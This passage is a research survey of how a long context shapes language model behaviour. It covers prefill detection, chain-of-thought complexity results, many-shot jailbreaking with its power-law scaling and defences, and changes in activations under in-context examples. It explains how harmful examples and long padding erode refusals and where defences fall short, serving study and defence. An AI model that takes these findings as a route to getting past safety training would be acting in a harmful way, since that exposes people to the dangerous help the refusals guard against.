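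Five chat models each read their own answers to 20 prompts and the other four models' answers to the same prompts. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models'. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which has had no training as an assistant, showed no such gap. The effect was nearly absent in chat models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

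These results are consistent with the equivalence because the experimenters pasted in all the answers, including the model's own. A model's computation doesn't depend on where a token came from, but it can depend on how unlikely the token was under the model's own predictions, which is called surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey found activations that track surprise. Steering Llama towards higher surprise made its next predictions less certain, and steering it towards lower surprise made them more certain.

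The model's own text may also lead to a separate region of activation space. The researchers compared conversations containing Llama's own turns with conversations in the same chat format where another model had written those turns. Activations tracked entropy and surprise along nearly perpendicular directions in the two cases. But steering along the entropy directions for self-written text barely changed the output, so most of this separation has no demonstrated effect on behaviour.

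When asked, models can sometimes report that text was inserted into their output. Llama often detected a prefill such as "Haggis is" after the request "Think of a food". Replacing the stored keys and values at the request's tokens with those from a request to describe haggis reduced the probability that the model would report a prefill to below 1 percent in four of five topics, and to 16 percent in the fifth. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with an intention it formed while reading the request. This comparison didn't depend on the activations that track surprise.

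Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested newer models with harmless choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. They kept only the questions on which a model's preference was stable across seven wordings, then inserted text that argued for the other option. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 percent of these insertions as text it had not written, depending on their position, and it never misidentified unaltered text as inserted. With more explicit instructions, it detected 95 percent of insertions into its reasoning.

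Whether Claude noticed inserted text was largely separate from whether it resisted it. After the researchers tampered with its reasoning, Claude returned to its usual preference in about half of cases, often without identifying the text as foreign. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether Claude noticed the insertion, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it resisted.

The evidence for a general sense of authorship is weak. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88 percent of inserted turns that described seriously harmful actions, but the researchers had no such turns that Claude had written itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny writing its own. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work on programming tasks. Some models also relied on formatting left behind by the test software. When Wang and colleagues only asked models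 to continue a conversation, the models almost never objected to replaced turns.

Pasted text can lead to different behaviour from the text the model would have written in its place, because the tokens differ. If the model happens to write an improbable sentence itself, that sentence puts it in the same state as an identical pasted sentence would, so no detection method that relies on activations can tell the two cases apart.

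### Writing adds steps of computation

Pasting a finished text recreates the states but skips the computation that produced the text. That computation can take many more sequential steps than reading the text does. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions at once, so a longer input adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. When the model writes a token, that token goes back in at the first layer and can build on everything before it. A 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out about 96,000 sequential layer steps.

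In a game with five cups, someone swaps two cups at a time, and after many swaps the player must say where each cup ended up. A model needs only one easy step per swap if it writes down the new order each time. If it must answer immediately, it has to combine all the swaps in the same number of layers no matter how many swaps there were.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) made the difference precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that simple circuits can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, with a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The power of a transformer that writes intermediate steps depends on how their number grows with the length of the input:

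- If it grows only logarithmically, the gain is small.
- If it grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check in one pass. Tracking the cups is a task of this kind.
- If it grows as a power of the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in a time that also grows as a power of the length.

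In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result for arithmetic and systems of linear equations. A transformer of fixed depth would have to increase in size faster than any power of the problem's length to give the answer directly, but one of constant size can solve the same problems if it writes out the derivation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer can reproduce any logical circuit with *T* components if it writes *T* steps.

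The claims about what a transformer cannot do in one pass rest on the assumption that the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, which contains the cup problem. The positive results show that suitable weights exist but don't guarantee that training finds them.

Extra length alone does not have the same effect. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer that reads extra blank tokens before answering remains within TC⁰, even when the number of blanks grows as a power of the input length. The gain from written reasoning therefore comes from feeding results back into the model, and anyone pasting in the same reasoning would first have to do the computation.

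### Contexts nobody would have typed

Feedback also leads to texts that anyone could paste but no user or tester would have thought to write. For example, after several hours of repairing a program, an agent may be reading 300,000 tokens of its own plans, failed commands and notes on what to try next. Such runs also mix the model's words with large amounts of outside text, and Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test how recognition works in that mixture.

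Small deviations can also compound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of a model departing from its normal behaviour in any given turn start at 1 to 99, and that each earlier deviation in the context triples them.

| Earlier deviations | Odds | Probability in the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | about 3% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | about 8% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | about 21% |
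| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |

On average, the first deviation takes 100 turns, the second another 34, the third another 12 and the fourth about 5 more. The model reaches four deviations after about 151 turns, compared with 400 if each turn were independent. A five-turn test would show a deviation only about 5 percent of the time, and two or more only about 0.3 percent, so it would provide almost no evidence about the tripling.

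Deviations may compound more slowly in real models, and a model that corrects its mistakes could become less likely to repeat them. The calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the earlier turns. A user who pasted four deviating turns into a new conversation would start at 45 percent, provided that those turns influenced the model as much as its own would.

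## How does behaviour change as harmful examples accumulate in one prompt?

Pasting a few deviating turns into a conversation can make the next deviation more likely, and experiments on many-shot jailbreaking have measured how much. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A many-shot jailbreak starts with a long invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, and ends with the request the attacker wants answered. The model continues the pattern in its context without any change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, also lets a model pick up a translation task from a few pairs of words.

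Putting many harmful examples in one prompt became practical when context windows grew. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and about a year later some held a million or more.

### From 5 examples to 256

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0. They used requests for harmful help (with weapons or disinformation, for instance), yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that the model was supposed to answer with an insult. Five examples had no effect on violent, deceitful or insulting answers, while 256 examples produced them consistently, though not every time. A prompt with 205 examples succeeded on 61 percent of the requests involving deception. The rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts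 reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all adopt the harmful behaviour on the personality questions. Another part of the team wrote its own code to repeat the attack on Claude 2.0, using HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Many-shot prompts succeeded more often than the other jailbreaks in that benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin.

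### The power law

Success rates say little about an attack that rarely works. If a hundred attempts all fail, the true chance of success could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability *P* that the model gave to a particular harmful response. They took the negative logarithm of *P*, which gets smaller as the response gets more likely, and averaged it over many requests. With *n* examples in the prompt, the average followed

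average of −ln *P* = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*.

*K* is the lower limit, however many examples the prompt contains. If *K* is zero, taking logarithms again turns the law into a straight line with intercept ln *C* and slope −*α*. The intercept describes how unlikely the harmful response is with very few examples, and the slope describes how quickly further examples make it more likely.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *C* = 20, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0.

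| Examples | Average of −ln *P* | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 4 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 16 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 64 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 256 | 1.25 | 29% |

If a defence doubles *C* to 40, the attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 29 percent. At 250 tokens per example, that is 256,000 tokens, which fits in a current context window. If a defence halves *α* to 0.25, the attacker needs 65,536 examples, or about 16 million tokens. When contexts are long, lowering *α* therefore protects the model much more than raising *C*.

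The law concerns the chance of one exact response. For a yes-or-no question, this is nearly the same as the chance of the behaviour itself. A harmful paragraph can be worded in many ways, so a model is far more likely to produce some harmful paragraph than a particular one.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of power-law curve on six sets of questions unrelated to safety, including trivia and common-sense reasoning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have steeper slopes, meaning they learned faster from examples. The researchers inferred that many-shot jailbreaking probably works through the same mechanisms as in-context learning, and that it might be hard to remove one without damaging the other. The matching curves are only suggestive, because different processes can follow power laws.

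### Can training flatten the slope?

In Anil and colleagues' experiments, ordinary safety training, both on example answers and by reinforcement learning, raised the intercept but left the slope roughly unchanged. They then trained models specifically on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, each followed by a harmless reply, and tested them with up to 30. Again, a harmful request by itself became less likely to succeed, but each additional example helped the attacker as much as before. They acknowledged that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a model with a limited context, but found that combining the examples with a short jailbreak made the attack work with fewer examples.

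Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but their training did flatten the slope. They trained on about 4,000 texts, a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. Half of the attacks contained the special markers that separate a user's turns from the model's, and the rest contained imitations, which an attacker would need if the service stripped the real markers from users' text.

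With 48 examples in the prompt, two other language models judged 3 to 4 percent of the original model's replies in the insult test appropriate, compared with 97 to 100 percent of the trained model's. On one set of harmful requests, the figure rose from about 55 percent to 98 percent after training. Stripping the markers without training stopped nearly all the attacks on three sets of harmful requests, but more than half of the replies in the insult test were still inappropriate.

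The trained model did as well as the original on a puzzle it could learn only from examples in the prompt. This is fairly good evidence that a developer can suppress many-shot jailbreaking without destroying in-context learning, at least in a small model.

Ackerman and Panickssery's result is weaker evidence that the slope stays flat in long contexts, because their tests hardly went beyond the lengths the model had trained on. The training attacks had 8 to 65 examples and the test attacks had at most 48. Anil and colleagues tested at up to three times their training length, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree, though Ackerman and Panickssery themselves credit the imitation markers. In their tests, some slope remained on one test set, and they projected that jailbreaks would return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, four times the context they could test.

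### Adding warnings to the prompt

A service can also alter the prompt before the model reads it. In the test with 205 examples, Anil and colleagues placed a written warning about jailbreaks before and after the attack, and the success rate fell from 61 percent to 2 percent. Putting examples of refusals in front of the attack reduced the rate only to 54 percent. The team did not measure whether the warnings made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

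The near-total success of the warnings may not carry over to other models. *PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) tested a similar reminder on Llama-3.1-8B, placed in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. With 64 examples, the reminder lowered the attack's success rate from 48 percent to 42 percent. With 128 examples, the rate was 42 percent without the reminder and 44 percent with it. The reminder may have worked poorly partly because it came before the examples, with no warning after them.

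### More examples do not always help

*PANDAS* mainly sought to make many-shot prompts more effective by changing the wording and topics of the examples, but it also measured the ordinary many-shot attack. The researchers gave each model up to three attempts at each of 520 harmful requests and counted a success if any attempt worked.

| Examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
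| 0 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 8 | 3% | 3% | 34% |
| 32 | 32% | 9% | 32% |
| 64 | 45% | 11% | 36% |
| 128 | 42% | 11% | 33% |

GLM-4-9B was about as vulnerable after 8 examples as after 128. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded most often with 64 examples. The decline after the peak was small, but it also appeared on the other two sets of requests. It was larger with the modified examples, where the success rate fell from 74 percent to 58 percent.

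The power law can level off if *K* is above zero, but it cannot reverse direction, so it does not describe these results at the longest lengths. Ma and colleagues offer two explanations but test neither. Models with about 8 billion parameters may make poor use of very long inputs, so the later examples add little. Alternatively, developers who knew about the attack may have trained their models to resist it at particular lengths. Meta did train Llama 3.1 to resist long-context attacks.

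### How newer models fare

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested many-shot prompts on o1-preview and o1-mini, early models that reason in writing before they answer. For arithmetic problems, they used examples that pushed the model towards a wrong answer, such as always replying "42". Longer prompts made the attack more successful, but at any given length its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. This happened even though nobody had trained the models to resist the attack. The text a model writes between the examples and its answer can therefore weaken the examples' influence.

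Reasoning helped less when it was debatable whether an answer broke the rules. Many-shot prompts succeeded on under 5 percent of a set of harmful requests, but on up to 25 percent when Zaremba and colleagues rephrased the requests in the past tense. More reasoning did not clearly reduce the success rate on the rephrased requests. The researchers attributed this to the ambiguity of the new wording, since a model might reasonably answer some of these requests.

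By July 2026, the best-defended models withstood a broad set of known jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed by experts. They looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than 75 percent of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the expert-designed attacks, 231 were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 385 against Grok 4.5. One of the 67 techniques inserted invented turns in which the model had already complied, so the result is indirect evidence about many-shot prompts. It doesn't show what several hundred such turns would do.

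Attacks fitted to a single request can still work on models that resist universal jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an automated search that kept adjusting its prompts succeeded on about 10 to 12 percent of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Prompts with only a few examples also still work on some models. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), they eventually succeeded on three of five harmful requests to GPT-5.4, though they never succeeded against six of ten OpenAI models.

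### Is it the length or the content?

A prompt with 256 harmful examples contains more harmful material than one with 5, but is also much longer. To separate the effect of length from that of harmful content, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, put a harmful request in long, harmless text on a related topic. They used 80 requests from HarmBench and counted an attack as successful only if the model gave harmful help. They also ran a many-shot attack for comparison.

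| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | Many-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |

A long prompt can evidently weaken refusals without harmful examples. In Llama and Qwen, harmless text weakened refusals more than the many-shot prompt did. In Gemini, the harmful examples had a much larger effect than harmless text, so the content mattered there. Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer, but it became worse at carrying out the requests, and its success rate fell slightly.

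Tests by Shah and colleagues suggest that the decline in safety depends on more than context length itself, which they describe as a primary cause. In Llama, unrelated text had a much smaller effect than related text of the same length. At a fixed length of 20,000 tokens, Llama and Qwen complied more often when the request came before the harmless text than when it came after.

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) make an even stronger case that context length matters. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, a single repeated exchange, or meaningless text. In Llama models, the harmless and meaningless material worked at least as well as the harmful examples. But the main experiments also told the model to play a malicious role. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context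 was nearly full. The malicious instruction therefore probably explains much of the effect, and the added text may have weakened the model's resistance to it.

Success in these experiments also fluctuated with length. It was high at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum. Before instruction tuning, harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones on Llama-3.1-8B, as one would expect from in-context learning. After tuning, harmless examples were more effective, perhaps because the training had taught the model to recognise long runs of harmful examples but not harmless ones.

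In the original study, Anil and colleagues varied the topics of the examples while keeping their number the same. For requests involving deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but examples from every topic except deception worked as well as examples about deception itself. They concluded that the variety of the examples matters, which length alone could not explain. Kim and colleagues, however, found no consistent advantage for varied topics and suggest that the difference may come from their use of existing public examples.

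*When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded agents' contexts with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and found that the same added length made some models refuse more often and others less often.

Some of the apparent effect of length may come from dilution, where harmful text makes up a smaller share of a longer input. *LongGuard* (2026) tested filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. The filters caught 76 percent of unsafe inputs at about 250 tokens, but only 25 percent when harmless text was added to reach 32,000 tokens. When the unsafe text was repeated throughout the longer input, they still caught about two-thirds. A safety-trained chat model could also miss a harmful request that makes up a tiny part of its context. Dilution would not explain many-shot jailbreaking, however, because nearly the whole prompt is harmful.

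### Out of reach, or only expensive?

Short prompts can probably also produce the behaviours in these studies. Forcing a model to begin its reply with a few compliant words can get past a refusal. GLM-4-9B needed only eight examples. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a single persuasive message succeeded on 0.7 to 9.5 percent of requests, even against recent Claude models.

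Under the power law, the probability of success starts very low but above zero. In the invented example above, a prompt with 16 examples succeeds 0.7 percent of the time, so an attacker would need about 103 attempts for an even chance of success. At 250 tokens per example, these attempts would use about 410,000 tokens. With 256 examples, two attempts would give roughly the same chance for 128,000 tokens. Both prompts can produce the behaviour, but the longer one does so with fewer tokens overall. Shah and colleagues found a similar trade-off with harmless text. When enough compute was available, a longer context increased success more than additional attempts did.

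The strongest evidence that some behaviours require a long context is the HarmBench result for Claude 2.0, where many-shot prompts beat every short attack in the comparison. If a developer trains a model mainly against short attacks, long prompts could be the only known method that still works. But attackers keep finding new short prompts, so a behaviour that appears to require a long context may need only a one-sentence prompt a year later.

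## What do accumulated examples and long contexts do to the activations?

The experiments on many-shot jailbreaking measured what models wrote, so they don't show whether the examples change how a model represents a harmful question or only what it writes in reply. Several groups have since recorded activations as the context grows. Some of their results seem to contradict each other, mainly because the groups measured different things.

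### A harmful question drifts towards the harmless side

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, put between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful question. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the prompt's last token and plotted them in two dimensions. The axes were the two directions along which activations varied most across a separate set of harmful and harmless prompts without examples. The axes therefore mainly show how harmful prompts differ from harmless ones.

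With one example, the activations lay among those of harmful prompts, and the models refused to answer. With 2, 4 and 8 examples, the activations moved step by step towards those of harmless prompts, and with 16 they lay entirely on the harmless side.

The same steady order in two models suggests that each example adds a little to the shift. But the researchers did not repeat the test with harmless examples, and Shah and colleagues found that harmless text also weakened Llama's refusals. Part of the shift could therefore come from the added length or the question-and-answer format.

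In these two dimensions, the examples move the activations for a harmful question to the side of the plot that short harmless prompts already reach, without producing activations in a new region. A monitor that looked for harmful requests along these axes would probably misclassify the question as harmless.

### Does a prompt full of examples act like training?

Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as implicit fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. For each example, a program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on the desired answer. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The proposal is that reading *N* harmful examples moves the question's activation *Z* about as far as one such training step would:

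Δ*Z* ≈ −(*η*/*N*) × Σ ∇*Z* · ∇*L*ᵢ

Here *L*ᵢ is the loss on example *i*, *η* is the step size, and ∇ is the rate at which a quantity changes with each weight. The sum runs over all the examples.

This is a first-order approximation, which replaces a curve with its tangent. It works well for small steps but badly for large ones. For example, *w*² has a slope of 6 at *w* = 3. Increasing *w* by 0.1 raises *w*² by 0.61, close to the predicted 0.6, but increasing *w* by 2 raises it by 16 instead of the predicted 12.

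The formula describes what a small training step would do to the activation. It doesn't show that reading the examples has the same effect, because the derivation assumes that the context acts as a training step. To support that assumption, the paper uses a result by Dherin and colleagues (2025), who showed that a change in a layer's input can be rewritten as a change in its weights. For example, if a weight is 2 and the context changes its input from 3 to 4, the output is 8, the same as if the input had stayed at 3 and the weight had risen to 8/3. But this rewriting works for any context, including a harmless one, so it can't show that harmful examples act like harmful training.

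The formula also divides by *N*, so if all the examples push the activation in the same direction, 16 of them should move it no further than one does, unless *η* grows with the number of examples. As written, the formula doesn't explain why the drift grows.

A direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and compare the two shifts, but the paper doesn't report this test. Mishra and colleagues note that earlier theoretical equivalences between in-context learning and gradient descent were hard to achieve in practice. For now, implicit fine-tuning is best treated as an analogy for the drift.

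### A refusal placed after the question

Chen and colleagues reasoned that if harmful examples act like harmful training, one example of a refusal might act like a corrective step. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds the same short exchange to every prompt, directly after the attacker's question. In it, a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines.

The researchers tested many-shot attacks with harmful requests from HarmBench and used another language model to judge the replies.

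| Model | Attack success without defence | With the added refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper is inconsistent about how many examples these attacks contained. Its results table lists 32, but the text reports the same success rates with 64 examples for Llama and 256 for Qwen.

The defence had little effect on ordinary use. Llama's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8 percent, and it refused 9.2 percent of harmless but suspicious-looking questions, up from 9.0 percent.

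In Llama and Qwen, activations never depend on later text, so a refusal placed after the question can't change the shift that the harmful examples cause in the question's activation. The researchers explain the result by adding an opposite shift from the refusal to that one, which can't be right for these two models.

The paper's test of different positions for the refusal also counts against the explanation. The attack on Llama still succeeded 58.0 percent of the time with the refusal before the harmful examples, and 42.5 percent with it in the middle of them. The refusal could have moved the question's activations back from either position, but it reduced the attack's success most when placed at the end, where it could not affect those activations.

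The refusal must therefore act on later positions, especially the one where the model begins its reply. The most recent example may have the most influence there, which would fit Ma and colleagues' finding that a safety reminder placed before the examples had little effect. Alternatively, the model may treat the security question as the one it should answer, and refuse that instead. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the model still solved the mathematics problems when the same refusal followed them.

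The defence also shows that the model can refuse a question whose activations still lie on the harmless side of the plot. The drift in activations at the question may contribute to the jailbreak, but it doesn't determine what the model will write.

### Examples as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process as a gradual change of belief. In this account, for example, a model starts with a low probability that the conversation calls for a psychopathic character. Each example of psychopathic answers is evidence that raises this probability, while steering changes the starting probability.

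Bayes' rule says that the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by a factor for the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives the equation

log-odds = *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*) + *am*.

Here *b* is the starting log-odds, *N* is the number of examples, and *γ* and *α* describe how much the examples count. The steering has strength *m* and effect *a* per unit. If every example counted equally, the second term would grow in proportion to *N*. The exponent is below 1 because later examples add less, consistent with the power law for many-shot prompts.

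The model becomes more likely than not to adopt the character when the log-odds pass zero. This happens at

*N*\* = (−(*b* + *am*)/*γ*)^(1/(1−*α*)).

As a made-up example, suppose the log-odds start at −6 and *N* examples add 0.5 × *N*^0.6. The switch comes when the log-odds reach zero, which takes 12^(1/0.6), or about 63, examples. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers that number to 8^(1/0.6), or 32.

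| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with steering worth +2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 8 | 1% | 9% |
| 16 | 3% | 20% |
| 32 | 12% | 50% |
| 63 | 50% | 88% |
| 128 | 96% | 99% |

In this case, the evidence grows smoothly, and each new example adds less than the one before, but the probability stays low for a long time and then climbs quickly. An abrupt change in behaviour therefore does not prove that there was an abrupt change inside the model.

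Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered yes-or-no questions about five characters: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, and convinced that life has no meaning. The researchers varied the number of examples from 0 to 128, tried 33 steering strengths, and fitted the equation's four constants to the average answers. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities on held-out data was 0.98, and the correlation for the number of examples at which behaviour switched was 0.97. The equation worked equally well for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, although that model took on the characters after only a few examples.

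The held-out data were steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fit. Many of the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the equation often had to predict a value between two nearby ones. The results are good evidence that the effects of examples and steering add up in log-odds over the range tested, but weaker evidence about much longer prompts. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science. Under very strong steering, the pattern broke down and the odds of each answer approached 50/50.

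"Belief" in this equation also describes behaviour. The researchers calculated it from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", not from the activations, so two very different internal states would count as the same belief if they led to the same answers.

### Further from the steered state

Mishra and colleagues call this account a useful abstraction but dispute that steering and examples do the same thing inside the model. They first proved that no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state. They then tested whether many examples bring a model closer to such a state, using ten harmful questions and three models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B.

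They first steered the model to suppress refusals and recorded its activations on each question and its answer. Then they gave the unsteered model the same questions and answers, preceded by 1 to 64 harmful examples, and measured the distance between the two sets of activations at each token. The baseline was the unsteered model with no examples.

Adding examples made the models behave more as they did under steering, but did not bring their activations closer to the steered ones. In Llama, the baseline activations were the closest, and the distance grew with more examples, even though the model stopped refusing some questions at 32 to 64 examples. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly, but never fell.

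The experiment is small, and the researchers again scored replies by searching for standard refusal phrases, which can overstate success. For example, when they gave Llama 64 examples and asked for a program to hack into a secure network, it offered a social media programme to promote one. They also did not test harmless examples, so some of the growing distance may come from having any long text before the question.

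Examples move a question towards compliance and away from the steered state at the same time. To see how this can happen, suppose the state has two coordinates. The first measures refusal and alone determines whether the model complies. The second measures something else that the examples change, such as the expected format. Steering lowers the first coordinate from 4 to 0 and leaves the second unchanged.

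| Situation | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Distance from steered state | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 2% |
| A few examples | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 12% |
| Many examples | 1 | 6 | 6.1 | 88% |
| Steering, no examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98% |

The first coordinate would drift steadily, as Chen and colleagues found. The chance of complying would rise along the kind of curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted. The distance across all coordinates would grow, as Mishra and colleagues observed in Llama. All three findings can therefore be true of one model.

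The numbers in this example are invented, so they don't prove that real models work this way. None of the three groups took all three measurements on the same prompts, and they used models of different sizes. Chen and colleagues compared the activations with those of harmless prompts, while Mishra and colleagues compared them with those of a steered model. Still, the example shows why distance across all coordinates is a poor way to judge whether a prompt is dangerous. Someone searching for prompts that imitate steering would reject a long list of harmful examples as a poor match, even though it produces the same behaviour as the steering.

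### Words can take on new meanings

So far we have looked at where an activation moves within a space whose directions keep their meaning. A long context can also change how a model's representations relate to one another.

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025) placed ordinary words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid, then took a random walk from neighbour to neighbour and wrote down each word they passed. Llama-3.1-8B read only the list of words. At each point in the list, the researchers averaged the model's activations for each word over the last 50 tokens.

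After enough of the walk, the averages formed a grid of their own, with neighbouring words close together. The researchers saw the same effect when they arranged the words in a ring. In an early layer, "apple" and "orange" were near each other, as their usual meanings would suggest. In a later layer, they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had put them.

To measure the change, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the activations of all neighbouring words:

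*E* = Σ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖².

Suppose that "apple", "car" and "bird" are in a row and that their activations have a single coordinate, with values 0, 5 and 1. Then *E* is (5 − 0)² + (1 − 5)² = 41. If the context changes the values to 0, 1 and 2, *E* falls to 2. In Llama, *E* reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. Larger grids needed more context before this improvement began.

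The new arrangement doesn't always replace the old one. When the researchers shuffled the days of the week around a ring, the usual Monday-to-Sunday order remained in the two directions along which the activations varied most, and the shuffled order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model still followed the shuffled order in its answers. An analysis of only the first two directions would have missed the change.

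The effect of context also depends on the kind of text. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) treated the activations at successive tokens as points on a path and measured how sharply the path turned, in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. On word-grid prompts, the path in Gemma 2 27B became straighter as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and the model's predictions improved too. In prompts made of separate questions and answers, the path straightened only where the text repeated a template, and the straightening had no clear relation to whether the model solved the task. Findings from random walks may therefore not carry over to many-shot prompts, which also consist of separate questions and answers.

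### Does the model use the new arrangement?

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that a model could predict the next word through a simple form of copying, without any map of the grid. Induction circuits are groups of attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict the word that followed it. In a random walk, that word is always a neighbour of the current word on the grid, so the prediction is valid. Disabling these heads made the model much worse at the task.

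Hosseini and colleagues found that the model predicted about equally well whether or not it had seen the same five-word walk before. They took this as a sign that it wasn't only copying. But the individual steps of the walk could still have occurred earlier, and those would be enough for a circuit that looks back one word at a time to copy from.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, find evidence for both mechanisms. They mixed walks from two networks that linked the words differently and found both layouts in the activations at once, in perpendicular directions. Copying alone would not easily explain this. When they transplanted activations in a late layer from one run to another, the model's preference for one layout transferred almost completely, so the model probably uses information in these activations to make its predictions.

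However, the model may be able to use this information only in a narrow setting. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the new arrangements in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was prefilled in their own turn, but struggled when it was in the user's message, even though only a few formatting tokens then separated it from the reply. The activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

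The researchers then gave the models a harder task, in which a few example pairs after the walk illustrated a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and the model had to apply it to a new word. The best accuracy was about 40 percent, on the smallest grid. Some models scored above 75 percent on the same grid when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could often work out the rule when they were given the layout directly. The activations also reflected the grid less faithfully in the example pairs than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues conclude that the new representations are largely inert, meaning that they are present but the models mostly don't use them to solve the task.

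A long context can thus change a model's representations in a striking way with little effect on what the model can do.

### When true and false change places

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a change in activations that did come with different answers from the model. They studied a direction for factual truth in Gemma 3 27B. To find it, they gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with either "yes" or "no" already filled in as the answer, and recorded the activation at that word. They then trained a classifier on these activations to give correct answers high scores and incorrect answers low ones.

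For each question, the margin is the score of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Scores of 3 and −2 give a margin of 5. If they later become −1 and 2, the margin falls to −3, and the classifier now rates the incorrect answer as truer.

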